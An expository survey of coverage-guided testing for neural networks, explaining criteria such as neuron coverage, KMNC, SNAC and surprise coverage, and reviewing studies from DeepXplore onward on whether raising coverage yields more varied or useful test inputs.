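# Novelty of generated test inputs and coverage gains in neural network testing

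## What coverage and novelty mean for a neural network

Coverage-guided testing is a family of methods for checking trained neural networks. The tester runs a set of inputs through a network, records how much of its internal activity they exercise, and searches for further inputs that exercise more. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea to neural networks from ordinary software engineering. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 89 papers on the subject, published between October 2017 and April 2025. According to the survey, most of this work assumes that tests are more likely to find errors when they reach more of a network's behaviour.

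How far that holds may depend on what causes the new activity. A photograph of an animal not yet in the test set will produce new activity, but adding random noise to a photograph already in the set may do so too. Either change can raise the coverage score, and because the score is a single number, it doesn't show which change raised it.

### Neurons, activations and test suites

A neural network consists of small computing units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron weights the numbers it receives from the previous layer, applies a fixed function to the result and passes on one number, called its activation for the network's current input. A training algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a large body of example data. In an image classifier, the first layers tend to respond to edges and colours and the last ones to larger features such as noses, wheels or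 headlights, though Pei and colleagues caution that one cannot always match a neuron to an object. Their networks range in size from LeNet-1, which reads handwritten digits and has 52 neurons, to ResNet-50, which classifies photographs and has 94,059.

A test suite is the set of inputs used to test the network. It usually starts as data held back from training. MNIST, a dataset of digit images used throughout this literature, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

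### Why testers borrowed coverage from ordinary software

In an ordinary program, statement coverage is the share of instructions that at least one test has run, and branch coverage is the same measure for the two sides of each "if". A test cannot expose a bug in a line it never runs, so low coverage is a clear warning. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) cites an engineering standard, ECSS-E-ST-40C, which requires 100% statement coverage for software at its two critical levels.

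A tester learns almost nothing about a neural network by counting the lines of code that run, because the same multiplications run whatever the picture shows. *CoCoFuzzing* (2021), a study of networks that process source code, notes that different inputs often run the same lines and take the same branches, yet the network can behave very differently because the values differ. Pei and colleagues found that, for most of the networks they tried, one randomly picked input reached 100% code coverage while exercising fewer than 10% of the neurons. They proposed counting the neurons an input exercises instead, treating each neuron roughly as a statement in a program.

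Neuron coverage is only loosely analogous to statement coverage, because a neuron with a low activation still passes a number on, while a statement that did not run had no effect on the result. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron's influence fades as its output falls and disappears only at zero. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) argue in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* that a single neuron is not an independent unit of computation, because neurons in a layer rise and fall together and process their input jointly. Most of the standard criteria still treat each neuron separately.

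### The standard criteria

Neuron coverage (NC) is the oldest. For a test suite T, a network with the set of neurons N, and a threshold t that the tester chooses,

NC(T) = (number of neurons in N whose activation exceeds t for at least one input in T) / |N|

where |N| is the number of neurons. (The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all inputs", but the definition in words requires only one.) In the paper's toy network of eight neurons, a picture of a red car pushes five above a threshold of zero, so NC is 5/8, or 62.5%.

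Ma and colleagues wanted something finer. They first run the whole training set through the network and note the lowest and highest activation of each neuron n, low(n) and high(n). K-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) cuts that range into k equal slices and counts the slices that the tests hit:

KMNC(T) = (number of slices hit by at least one input in T, summed over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

One input gives each neuron one activation, so it fills at most one slice per neuron and adds at most 1/k to the score. A suite therefore needs at least k inputs to reach 100%. Ma and colleagues used k = 1,000 and k = 10,000.

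Activations outside the training range get scores of their own. Write U for the number of neurons that some test drives above high(n), and L for the number that some test drives below low(n). Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) are then

NBC(T) = (U + L) / (2 × |N|)

SNAC(T) = U / |N|

The training data score zero on both NBC and SNAC by construction. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) treats SNAC as a subset of NBC and therefore does not use it to guide a separate search.

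The top-k criteria, also from *DeepGauge*, use activation ranks within a layer instead of absolute values. For each input, the tester marks the k most active neurons in every layer. Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) is the share of all neurons marked for at least one input. Top-k neuron patterns (TKNP) is the number of different combinations of marked neurons across the layers, so it is not a percentage.

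All of these throw away how far an activation went. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, made that complaint and proposed to measure each input's distance from the training data directly. They record the activations of a chosen group of neurons as a list, the activation trace. The likelihood-based version of surprise estimates how densely the training traces crowd around the trace of a new input x, and takes

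LSA(x) = −log(estimated density at x)

so that an input in a sparsely populated region scores high. The distance-based version, which suits classifiers only, is a ratio:

DSA(x) = a / b

Here a is the distance from the trace of x to the nearest training trace in the class the network predicts for x, and b is the distance from that neighbour to the nearest training trace in any other class. A value near 1 means that x is about as far from its predicted class as that neighbour is from the nearest other class. A later version uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far x is from the average of its class, adjusted for how widely the class spreads in each direction.

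Surprise coverage turns these scores into a property of a whole suite. The tester picks an upper bound, divides the interval from zero to that bound into n equal buckets, and computes

SC(T) = (number of buckets that contain the surprise of at least one input in T) / n

The bound is necessary because surprise has no natural maximum, and inputs beyond some point are not useful tests. A traffic sign, for example, would have a high surprise value for a classifier of animal photographs but would not test it usefully. Each input has one surprise value and fills at most one bucket, so full coverage requires inputs that range from familiar to strange. *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with neuron and layer criteria, which a few inputs with common patterns can often satisfy. Surprise coverage also misses some differences between inputs, because two equally surprising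 inputs count once even if they are surprising for unrelated reasons.

*TensorFuzz* (2018), by Odena and colleagues, links coverage and novelty most literally. Its program stores an activation vector for each input it keeps, finds the stored vector nearest to that of a new input, and keeps the new input if the distance between the two vectors exceeds a threshold. Later authors call the number of stored vectors cluster-based coverage.

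*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) lists three properties that a score needs to work as a coverage criterion. Adding tests must never lower the score, the order of the tests must not matter, and the score must have a known maximum so that a tester knows when to stop. Criteria that count slices or thresholds have the first two properties by design. The paper criticizes Neural Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues built from the variances and covariances of activations within each layer.

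The abbreviations "CC" and "IDC" have different meanings in different papers, so only the full names are safe to use. "CC" stands for cluster-based coverage in Yuan and colleagues and for causal coverage in the 2026 critique. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021), "IDC" is importance-driven coverage, which depends on activations inside the network. *TEASMA* uses "IDC" for input distribution coverage, which does not use the network's internals. The 2026 critique calls this same method input domain coverage.

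### A worked example with two neurons

In this example, a layer has two neurons, each with a training range of 0 to 1, and the test suite contains one image, A, with activations (0.9, 0.1). There are three candidates to add. B is a noisy copy of A, with activations (0.95, 0.12). C is a noisier copy, with activations (1.05, 0.1). D shows an object of a class not in the suite and has activations (0.1, 0.9). The table shows the score for A alone and after adding each candidate separately.

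| Criterion | A alone | A and B | A and C | A and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| KMNC, ten slices | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| SNAC | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| NBC | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| TKNC, k = 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| TKNP, k = 1 | 1 pattern | 1 pattern | 1 pattern | 2 patterns |

A tester who follows NC or KMNC keeps the new object and discards both noisy copies, while one who follows SNAC keeps the noisier copy and discards the new object. The images are the same in both cases, so the criterion alone determines whether noise or new content counts as progress.

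The settings matter nearly as much. If the NC threshold is lowered from 0.75 to 0.11, the faint copy B raises the second neuron above the threshold and gains as much coverage as D. At a threshold of zero, A alone scores 100%, so no candidate can add anything. For KMNC, the table assumes that each slice includes its lower edge, which puts 0.9 in the top slice, but Ma and colleagues do not specify this. If each slice includes its upper edge instead, A falls into the slice below, and B fills two new slices, as many as D. With a hundred slices, B ties with D under either assumption. With the thousand or ten thousand slices used in the original experiments, even very slight noise can move an activation into a new slice.

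The distance rule of *TensorFuzz* behaves similarly. B is about 0.05 from A, C is 0.15 away, and D is about 1.13 away. A cut-off of 0.5 admits only D, a cut-off of 0.1 also admits C, and a cut-off of 0.01 admits all three.

The example favors the criteria by placing the new object far from A and the noisy copies near A. Real networks may not follow this pattern. The 2026 critique notes that two images that look almost the same to a person can produce very different activations, and two that look very different can produce similar ones.

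### Size, distance, diversity and validity

When a paper reports that generated inputs raised coverage, at least four properties of the test suite may have changed, and they are easy to confuse.

Of the things that affect coverage, suite size is the easiest to overlook. Adding tests can never lower a suite's score on a counting criterion, so a larger suite has an advantage regardless of its contents. In the first *DeepGauge* experiments, Ma and colleagues ran the 10,000 MNIST test images through LeNet-5, a digit reader with 268 neurons. They then ran the same images plus 10,000 adversarial images, which are real images with a small computed disturbance designed to make the network err. KMNC with 1,000 slices rose from 68.5% to between 71.2% and 73.8%, depending on the method that produced the disturbance. They did not test the effect of adding 10,000 ordinary digits instead, so these figures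 don't show how much of the rise came from the disturbance and how much from the extra images. Size does not explain everything, however, since SNAC on the same network rose from 14.9% to 23.5% with one kind of adversarial image and stayed at 14.9% with another, although both suites had doubled in size.

Surprise measures how far a single input lies from the training data, while diversity measures how much the inputs in a suite differ from one another. A thousand near-copies of one bizarre image lie far from the training data but have hardly any diversity. The training set itself is diverse without being at any distance from the training data. Diversity has to be measured in some space, and the 2026 critique names three for images. Distances between pixels partly match human perception. Distances in a learned feature space, such as the compressed code of an autoencoder (a network trained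 to shrink an image and rebuild it), tend to follow changes of meaning. Distances between activations reflect how the tested network separates the images, which may agree with neither of the other two. A suite of noisy copies can therefore look repetitive in the first two spaces and varied in the third. Geometric diversity, one of the black-box measures, does not use the tested network's activations.

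Diversity is also not the same as coverage. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues give the example of a suite of mostly rare corner cases, which may be very diverse but still leave most ordinary cases untested.

A test input is valid if it belongs to the kind of data that the network is meant to handle. Researchers check this in different ways. Pei and colleagues wrote rules for each kind of data. For images, pixel values had to stay between 0 and 255, and changes had to imitate darker or brighter light, a blocked patch of lens, or specks of dirt. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) reviewed existing test generators, including *TensorFuzz*, and found that none checked whether its inputs followed the distribution of the training data. Some later studies train a separate model to check this. Validity is especially important for boundary criteria such as NBC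 and SNAC, which count only activations that no training input produced, because both an unusual but valid photograph and a meaningless image can produce such activations.

### Three meanings of "random input"

Claims that random inputs do well or badly at coverage are hard to compare, because "random" has at least three meanings here.

One way to choose test inputs is to pick real data at random, without regard to coverage. Pei and colleagues compared *DeepXplore* against "randomly picked" inputs of this kind, which were real digits, photographs or files. Such inputs are as valid as the dataset they come from.

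In the second, the tester changes real data at random. Yuan and colleagues chose 100 test images and added white noise between -0.1 and 0.1 to each pixel value, repeating this until they had as many noisy copies as there were images in the full test set. For text, they shuffled the words of 100 selected sentences. Shuffling can destroy a sentence's meaning, whereas noise this faint doesn't change the subject of a photograph.

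In the third meaning, the input consists of randomly chosen pixels or words and isn't based on a real example. There is no correct answer for an image classifier to give for such an input. Some networks, however, normally take random numbers as input. For example, the image generator BigGAN, which Yuan and colleagues also tested, turns random numbers and a class label into a picture.

Pei and colleagues shift between two of these senses in their argument for coverage. For ordinary software, they describe a program that fails only on the value 0xdeadbeef, which a tester drawing numbers at random will almost never hit. Their network example is a classifier that mistakes a face with a red nose, such as a clown's, for a car because red usually goes with cars. Ordinary testing would miss this error because few photographs show red noses. The random inputs come from all possible values in the software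 example, but from the photographs people happen to have in the network example. The red-nose example does not show whether inputs drawn at random from all possible pixel values would exercise many neurons or few.

### The fuzzing loop

Fuzzing tests a program by running it on many altered inputs to see which ones make it fail. *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes how coverage-guided fuzzing works in ordinary software. The fuzzer picks a stored input (a seed), alters it, for instance by flipping bits, and runs the program on the altered input. It reports any crash, stores that input if it reached code that no earlier input had reached, and repeats the process.

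*TensorFuzz* introduced the loop for neural networks, and *DeepHunter* is a clear example of it. The fuzzer draws seeds from a pool of real images and alters each one with a randomly chosen transformation and random parameters. It can change the image's contrast, brightness, blur or noise, or it can shift, scale, shear or rotate the image. It can use the first four transformations repeatedly, but it can use only one of the last four, once, in the whole series of changes to an original image, because repeated distortions of shape soon make an image meaningless.

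The fuzzer then checks whether each altered image is valid. If the alteration changed fewer than a set fraction of the pixels, it may change them by any amount. Otherwise, no pixel may change by more than a set fraction of the full scale of 255. The fuzzer tries again with any image that fails the check and runs the network on those that pass. It records wrong predictions as failures and computes coverage for the remaining images as a batch. If the batch raises coverage, the fuzzer adds the whole batch to the pool, which may include images that added no coverage themselves.

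Recent versions follow the same outline but change individual steps. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a baseline loop that moves each altered input back into a permitted region before running it, and keeps the input if neuron coverage rises or the network violates a stated property. Vekariya and colleagues start from images that the network classifies correctly and drop the pixel limits, since fog, rain or motion blur alter a whole image without making it unrealistic. They rely on their choice of transformations to keep the images realistic.

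They also count a mutant as a gain if it is more surprising than the seed it came from, whether or not it fills an empty bucket of the suite. The queue can therefore fill with images of similar surprise, as long as each is more surprising than its own parent. The search moves steadily away from the training data without any pressure towards variety.

To recognise a wrong prediction, the fuzzer needs the right answer, so it assumes that the altered image still shows what the seed showed. Xie and colleagues design their alterations to preserve that content. Whatever the coverage criterion, any coverage gain in such a loop therefore comes from changes meant to leave the content alone, and new content can enter only through the seeds. This makes the number of seeds the fuzzer uses important. Vekariya and colleagues measured the share of starting images that led to at least one failure, averaged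 over four image datasets. The share was 6.99% with the selection rule of *TensorFuzz*, which draws the next seed from the five newest entries and one random one. It was 64.61% with the *DeepHunter* rule, which makes a seed less likely to be chosen the more often the fuzzer has mutated it. Adding a cap on the number of mutations per starting image raised it to 77.58%.

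## DeepXplore's claim that coverage brings diversity, and later tests of it

Pei and colleagues included neuron coverage in DeepXplore to diversify the errors it finds. A program that searches only for errors may keep finding the same error in slightly different forms. They expected that a second goal, activating neurons that no earlier test had activated, would push the search towards different errors. Most later studies tested the broader question of whether test suites with higher coverage are better, and their results were largely negative.

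### How DeepXplore changes an input

DeepXplore needs at least two networks that do the same task, and the paper uses three for each dataset. The tool treats disagreement between them as a sign of error. If two classifiers label an image a car and a third labels it a face, at least one of them is wrong, so no one has to supply the correct label.

The search starts from a seed that all the networks put in the same class c. The program picks one network j at random and changes the input x so as to raise

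J(x) = (sum of F_k(x)[c] over every network k except j) − λ1 · F_j(x)[c] + λ2 · f_n(x)

Here F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c, and f_n(x) is the activation of a neuron n that no stored input has yet switched on. Raising the sum keeps the other networks on the original class, lowering F_j pulls network j away from it, and raising f_n switches on the unused neuron. The weights λ1 and λ2 balance these three goals, and setting λ2 to zero removes the coverage goal.

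J is a differentiable function of the input, so the program can compute its gradient, which lists how fast J would rise as each pixel's value increased. DeepXplore keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the input, the reverse of what happens in training. At each step, the program picks an unused neuron, computes the gradient, modifies the gradient to satisfy the validity rules and adds a multiple of it to the input. Once network j disagrees with the others, the program stores the input, records which neurons it switched on and moves to the next seed. It cycles through the seeds until it reaches the tester's coverage target.

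The lighting rule affects how to read the results because Pei and colleagues used it alone in every image experiment except a gallery of examples, which they produced with all three of their image validity rules. Under the lighting rule, the program must add the same amount to every pixel or subtract it from every pixel, depending on the average of the gradient.

### The evidence in the original paper

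To compare NC with code coverage, Pei and colleagues ran ten randomly picked test inputs through each of fifteen networks. They counted a neuron as covered if its activation, rescaled to between 0 and 1 within its layer, exceeded 0.75. The ten inputs reached 100% code coverage on every network. The highest NC was 33.1%, on one of the digit-recognition networks, and NC on the photograph and driving networks was between 0.3% and 3.9%. But almost any count of internal activity would start low and rise with more inputs, so the comparison is evidence against code coverage but only weak evidence for NC.

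A second experiment tested more directly whether neuron coverage reflects differences in meaning. The team ran 100 pairs of MNIST images showing the same digit and 100 pairs showing different digits through LeNet-5. A single image activated about 84 of the network's 268 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, and two images of different digits shared 45.9. So a second image of the same digit added about 10 neurons to the first one's total, while an image of another digit added about 38.

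This is the paper's best evidence that NC responds to content. However, it comes from one small network, and the experiment did not measure how many neurons a noisy copy of the first image would have added.

### Diversity as distance from the seed

The claim about diversity rests on a third experiment. Pei and colleagues picked 2,000 seeds from the MNIST test images and ran DeepXplore with the coverage goal switched off (λ2 = 0) and on (λ2 = 1). They did this three times, with an NC threshold of 0.25. They measured diversity as the average L1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes over all pixels) between the generated images and their seeds.

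| Run | Distance, goal off | Distance, goal on | NC, off | NC, on | Disagreements, off | Disagreements, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237.9 | 283.3 | 69.4% | 70.6% | 871 | 776 |
| 2 | 194.6 | 253.2 | 66.7% | 67.8% | 789 | 680 |
| 3 | 170.8 | 182.7 | 68.9% | 70.2% | 734 | 658 |

The distance rose by 19%, 30% and 7% in the three runs, although neuron coverage rose by little more than one percentage point. Pei and colleagues concluded that even small increases in coverage can improve diversity a good deal.

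The measure doesn't support that reading, because it compares each generated image with its seed and not with the other generated images. A hundred identical images would score as well as a hundred different ones if they were equally far from their seeds. It measures novelty in pixel space, with the seed as the reference set, and misses changes of meaning. A few added strokes can turn a 3 into an 8 at a small L1 distance, while shifting a digit sideways by two pixels produces a large L1 distance without changing its meaning.

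The lighting rule makes this problem worse. It only lets the program brighten or darken the whole image, so all the images made from one seed differ only in brightness, except at pixels that reach the minimum or maximum value. A larger distance then means a stronger change of lighting. Brightening all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives an L1 distance of about 235.

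The increase may also come from longer searches. The coverage goal competes with the goal of making the networks disagree, so the search may take more steps, and end further from the seed, before it succeeds. The paper's timings fit this explanation. As λ2 went from 0.5 to 3, the time to the first disagreement rose from 0.19 to 0.26 seconds on MNIST, and it also rose on the other four datasets.

The coverage goal also reduced the number of disagreements found by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues accept this and argue that the number of failures is a poor measure of a suite, since a tester can multiply one failure by making tiny changes to it. They suggest that the search found fewer repeated failures with a single cause and more varied ones instead. That hypothesis is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it because it counted disagreements rather than faults.

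### Pushing coverage up inside an attack

A more systematic test came from Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They started from two standard attacks, which are methods of making adversarial images. Projected gradient descent (PGD) increases the network's error as far as it can without changing any pixel by more than a fixed limit. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed limit and instead weighs the size of the disturbance against its effect. To each attack the team added a penalty:

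λ · (sum over layers of the divergence between the layer's activations and a uniform distribution)

The penalty is zero when all the neurons in a layer are equally active. An attack designed to keep it small therefore raises many weakly active neurons towards the average at once, whereas DeepXplore targets individual neurons.

They applied this to four networks for MNIST, two for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and two that choose a steering angle from a road image. To keep suite size from influencing the comparison, each suite contained 100 disturbed images, drawn equally from all classes. Varying the attack, its settings, the targeted layers and λ gave 2,095 suites. At a threshold of 0.2, the penalty raised NC by an average of 17% of its original value, but by 55% on one digit network and only 4% and 7% on the two CIFAR-10 networks.

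The team judged the suites on defects, naturalness and bias. They measured defects by the attack success rate, the share of images that the network got wrong. It fell steadily as they raised the weight of the penalty, from 65% at λ = 0 to 53% at λ = 1 and 35% at λ = 100,000. This large drop is an effect of the penalty but not necessarily of coverage, because an attack with any second goal will usually succeed less often, and the study had no unrelated second goal for comparison. The correlations between NC and attack success are much weaker. Of the 64 correlations (eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds), 33 were negative and only 2 were strongly positive (0.7 or more). Averaged over networks, they lay between −0.38 and 0.10. The data thus show that NC does not predict attack success, but they give less support to the stronger claim that raising NC reduces it.

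The evidence on naturalness is clearer. One of the two measures, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares features that a separate image classifier computes from the disturbed images and from the originals. A higher FID means less natural images. The team left out MNIST because FID suits natural photographs. FID rose with NC in 24 of the 32 correlations, and the average correlation over networks was positive for both attacks at every threshold, reaching 0.53. In one pair of suites, NC rose from 0.29 to 0.33 while FID rose from 0.10 to 2.96, and the second suite is visibly noisier. The other measure, the Inception Score, gave mixed results, and more than half of the PGD correlations across the two measures were not statistically significant.

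To measure bias, Harel-Canada and colleagues borrowed an evenness score from ecology. It equals 1 when the network's predictions spread equally over all classes and 0 when they all fall in one. They conclude that higher NC brings more biased predictions, but the averages in their table are all positive, from 0.01 to 0.35, which means slightly more even predictions. The evenness score also conflicts with the defect score, because each suite begins with equal numbers of every class, so a suite on which every attack fails gets a nearly perfect evenness score.

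The case for bias rests mainly on one example. The team measured how many neurons each digit switches on and found that 8 ranked near the top at most thresholds and 6 near the bottom. They then took 30 correctly classified images of each digit and disturbed them to raise NC. Coverage at a threshold of 0.2 rose by about 40%, to 0.34, and the network now labelled 45% of the images as 8. (The paper gives the suite an evenness of 0.26, which can't be right, since a suite with 45% of its predictions in one class scores at least 0.30.) The search had raised coverage by adding features of 8, a digit that switches on many neurons. The images still came from the same ten digits, so the higher coverage came with less variety in the network's output and no new content.

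The team also ran the original DeepXplore program and found no strong positive correlation between NC and any of the three properties. Many of the driving images DeepXplore generated had turned completely white but kept their original steering labels.

### Coverage-raising images as training data

Testers often repair a network by adding failing inputs to the training data and retraining. Pei and colleagues reported that adding 100 DeepXplore images to the MNIST training data improved accuracy by 1–3% more than adding the same number of random or adversarial images. But DeepXplore images differ from the others in more than coverage, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the coverage goal.

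Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, came closer to isolating the effect of raising coverage. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers and satellite images. They split the training data into portions and randomly altered the images in each, for example by rotating, blurring or brightening them, or by adding noise. They kept only altered images that the network misclassified, and sorted these into those that raised coverage above that of the training data and those that left it unchanged. They trained one series of networks further on the first group and another on the second, and generated new tests for the updated network after each round.

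Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between the two series on any of eleven measures, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487, all above the usual cut-off of 0.05. If coverage identifies valuable tests, the first series should have done better. Both series consisted of failures, which makes this a fairer test of coverage than a comparison between failures and ordinary data.

The lack of a significant difference does not show that the two groups are equally useful, and the study reports p-values without the size of the differences. Several measures have the same p-value, which suggests that the rank test used few observations. Only three of the eleven measures concern the network's accuracy or confidence. The rest describe the adversarial images used to test it, such as how much an attack had to distort them or whether they still fooled the network after blurring. The team made every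 image by altering a training image, so both groups contained old content in a new form. The study therefore suggests that coverage is a poor guide to which altered copies are worth keeping, but it does not show whether coverage can be used to identify new content.

### Suites of equal size

In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) added a control missing from the first *DeepGauge* experiments by comparing adversarial images with an equal number of additional ordinary images. On a ResNet-20 network, 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images gave a KMNC of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.83%, while adding the other 5,000 ordinary test images raised it to 64.50%. On this network, adversarial perturbation therefore gave no coverage gain beyond that from adding more real data.

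In the main study, they fixed the suite size at 100, 500 or 1,000 inputs and built 500 suites for each setting, mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions. Each setting combined one method of disturbing the inputs with one of nine pairings of a network and a dataset, which covered photographs, digits, driving and speech. They then correlated each coverage score with the share of adversarial inputs in the suite. The table summarises the results for suites of 1,000 inputs across the 29 settings.

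| Criterion | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation | Settings at 0.4 or above | Settings at −0.4 or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC | −0.86 | 0.34 | 0 | 2 |
| TKNC | −0.98 | 0.53 | 2 | 8 |
| KMNC | −0.99 | 0.58 | 1 | 7 |
| NBC | −0.67 | 0.79 | 3 | 1 |
| SNAC | −0.65 | 0.81 | 5 | 1 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood-based | −0.25 | 0.99 | 13 | 0 |
| Surprise coverage, distance-based (25 settings) | −0.74 | 0.78 | 5 | 5 |

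NC's correlation never reached 0.4, the level Chen and colleagues define as moderate. For KMNC and TKNC, moderate or strong negative correlations outnumbered positive ones. In the settings with negative correlations, ordinary inputs covered more of the network's range than the same number of disturbed ones. When the team blocked out patches of the road image for one driving network, the share of altered images had a correlation of −0.99 with KMNC and 0.81 with SNAC. This is probably because the patches moved activations out of the training range, where SNAC counts them and KMNC does not.

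The team tested Sign-Sign coverage in a smaller experiment because it was too slow for the main study. This criterion is based on whether a change of sign in one neuron independently changes the sign of another in a neighbouring layer. On 200 suites of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with one network (VGG-16) and one attack, its correlation with the share of adversarial images was −0.54. For the same network and attack, the correlation was −0.18 for NC and 0.12 for KMNC.

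Chen and colleagues treat the share of adversarial inputs as a sign of an effective suite, and by that standard a low or negative correlation with coverage is a failure. An adversarial image, though, shows the same thing as the image it came from, so a tester who wants coverage to reward new content and ignore injected noise would prefer that adversarial copies gain no more coverage than real images. By this second standard KMNC does better than SNAC, although neither result shows that KMNC rewards new content. When the suites contained only ordinary inputs, coverage had no significant correlation with the share of errors in 74% of cases and at most a weak one in the rest. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of natural errors, which left the suites with nearly equal error shares.

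### Replies in defence of coverage

Harel-Canada and colleagues measured the correlation between NC and attack success at thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75, and NC was not a useful predictor at any of them. This counts against the reply that the critics used a bad threshold. The threshold does affect how much coverage can increase. In their undisturbed suites, NC averaged 1.2% at a threshold of 0.75 but 86% at 0, DeepXplore's default, which left hardly anything to gain.

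Finer criteria offer a more promising defence, and the results for SNAC give it some support, but they depend on the attack. On ResNet-20, SNAC's correlation with the share of adversarial images was 0.72 for the fast gradient sign method, which takes one large step, and at most 0.14 for three attacks that keep the disturbance small. Chen and colleagues point out that the one-step method is more likely to produce images far from ordinary ones, even irrelevant ones, which easily push activations beyond the training range. SNAC may therefore reflect the strength of the noise. Sign-Sign coverage, which is finer still, did worse than NC in the one setting where Chen and colleagues tried it. Yuan and colleagues instead used NLC to guide fuzzing.

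Likelihood-based surprise coverage has the best record in the table, with correlations above 0.9 on MNIST. Its weakness is that the tester must choose an upper bound. Chen and colleagues originally set the bound at the surprise value of their most surprising input. When they lowered it to exclude roughly the most surprising tenth of inputs, the correlations fell to between −0.23 and 0.08 on MNIST, and from 0.54–0.71 to about −0.85 on ResNet-20. A tester who uses the bound as intended, to exclude irrelevant inputs, could therefore get the opposite result.

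The replication by Yang and colleagues also contains a finding in favour of coverage-guided testing. Gradient-based attacks caused more failures than the coverage-guided fuzzer did, but networks retrained on such attacks got significantly worse at the fuzzer's tests (p = 0.024). This held even when the fuzzer could change only contrast, brightness, pixel values and noise, so it wasn't due to rotation or blur. The fuzzer evidently finds failures that the attacks miss. It is less clear whether this is because of coverage, since a fuzzer that made the same changes without using coverage might find them too, and the team did not run one.

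The best reply is probably that Pei and colleagues expected coverage to produce more varied failures, and warned against judging a suite by how many it finds. Attack success rate, the share of adversarial inputs and the accuracy of a retrained network do not measure the number of distinct faults. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate errors with different causes, which they say takes a great deal of manual work. These studies therefore leave the original claim about diversity largely untested, although DeepXplore's own evidence for it was weak.

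### Whether 100% coverage is a sensible goal

A neuron with low activation may not mark a gap in the tests the way an unrun line of code does. Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, recorded every neuron's output in LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 for 100 test images of each digit. Images of the same digit produced very similar outputs on the same neurons, while outputs for different digits differed clearly. No single image came close to 100% neuron coverage (NC). They infer that an input's class largely determines which neurons it activates, and that raising NC blindly is unreasonable.

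Pei and colleagues had seen much the same pattern in their pairs of digits and drew the opposite conclusion, that NC is a good measure because different classes activate different neurons. The two positions are partly compatible, because a suite can approach 100% coverage even if each image activates only a third of the network. The pattern does imply that coverage should rise quickly as a suite adds new classes and then level off. Once every class is present, further gains have to come from unusual members of a class or from inputs that belong to no class.

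At a threshold of 0.75, the 10,000 images in the full MNIST test set covered 57.7% of LeNet-1's neurons, so 22 of its 52 neurons never passed the threshold. The same images covered 83.6% of LeNet-5's neurons. Reaching 100% would require inputs unlike any of those digits, and a gradient search does not favor strange but legible digits over meaningless ones. A tester could add noise to change the remaining neurons' activations, but the size of the effect varies. Pu and colleagues added small random noise to test images and found that activations shifted more in a network with standard training than in two networks trained to resist attacks. By contrast, the test set of PDF files alone covered 100% of the neurons in the malware detectors, so whether real data can reach full coverage depends on the network.

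Full coverage can also be too easy to reach. After excluding the fully connected layers, where some neurons were very hard to activate, DeepXplore reached 100% NC on the digit networks in about seven seconds. It used only lighting changes and nine seeds, too few to include all ten digits. Harel-Canada and colleagues make the same objection with a simple example. Suppose one neuron in a driving network detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. A single picture containing both gives 100% coverage, though the tester has not tried an empty road, a vehicle alone or a stop sign alone. With n such neurons, 2^n combinations of on and off are possible, but a search that maximises NC needs only the one in which every neuron is on.

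## Random-pixel images compared with training images

Luo, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Functional Test Generation for Deep Neural Network IPs*, found that an image of pure noise, with every pixel drawn at random, exercised far less of the network than a training image. One might have expected noise to do well, because a search for neuron coverage (NC) can drift towards meaningless images. Comparing noise with real data is the simplest way to check this, but few researchers have done so directly.

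### Counting parameters

Luo and colleagues were not looking for wrong predictions. They imagined a company that sells a trained network as a sealed product and a buyer who wants to check that nobody has tampered with its parameters, the weights and other constants that training sets. The buyer can only run test inputs and compare the outputs with those the seller recorded. An input can reveal a change to a parameter only if that parameter affects the output for that input. Luo and colleagues therefore call a parameter θ activated by an input x if

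∇θ F(x) ≠ 0

where F(x) is the network's output and the gradient measures how fast the output changes as θ changes. Some networks use Tanh, an activation function that flattens out at both ends, where the gradient becomes tiny without reaching zero. For these, the gradient has to exceed a small value instead. The validation coverage of one input is

VC(x) = (number of parameters that x activates) / (total number of parameters)

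and the validation coverage of a set counts every parameter that at least one of its inputs activates.

The team trained a Tanh network on MNIST, with 98.9% accuracy, and a ReLU network on CIFAR-10, with 84.26% accuracy. ReLU is a function that turns every negative value into zero. For each network, they picked 1,000 images from each of three sources, measured the coverage of each image separately, and averaged the results. Training images activated 46% of the parameters in the MNIST network and 36% in the CIFAR-10 network, while images of Gaussian noise activated 13% and 12%. Coverage for photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, fell between these values on both networks.

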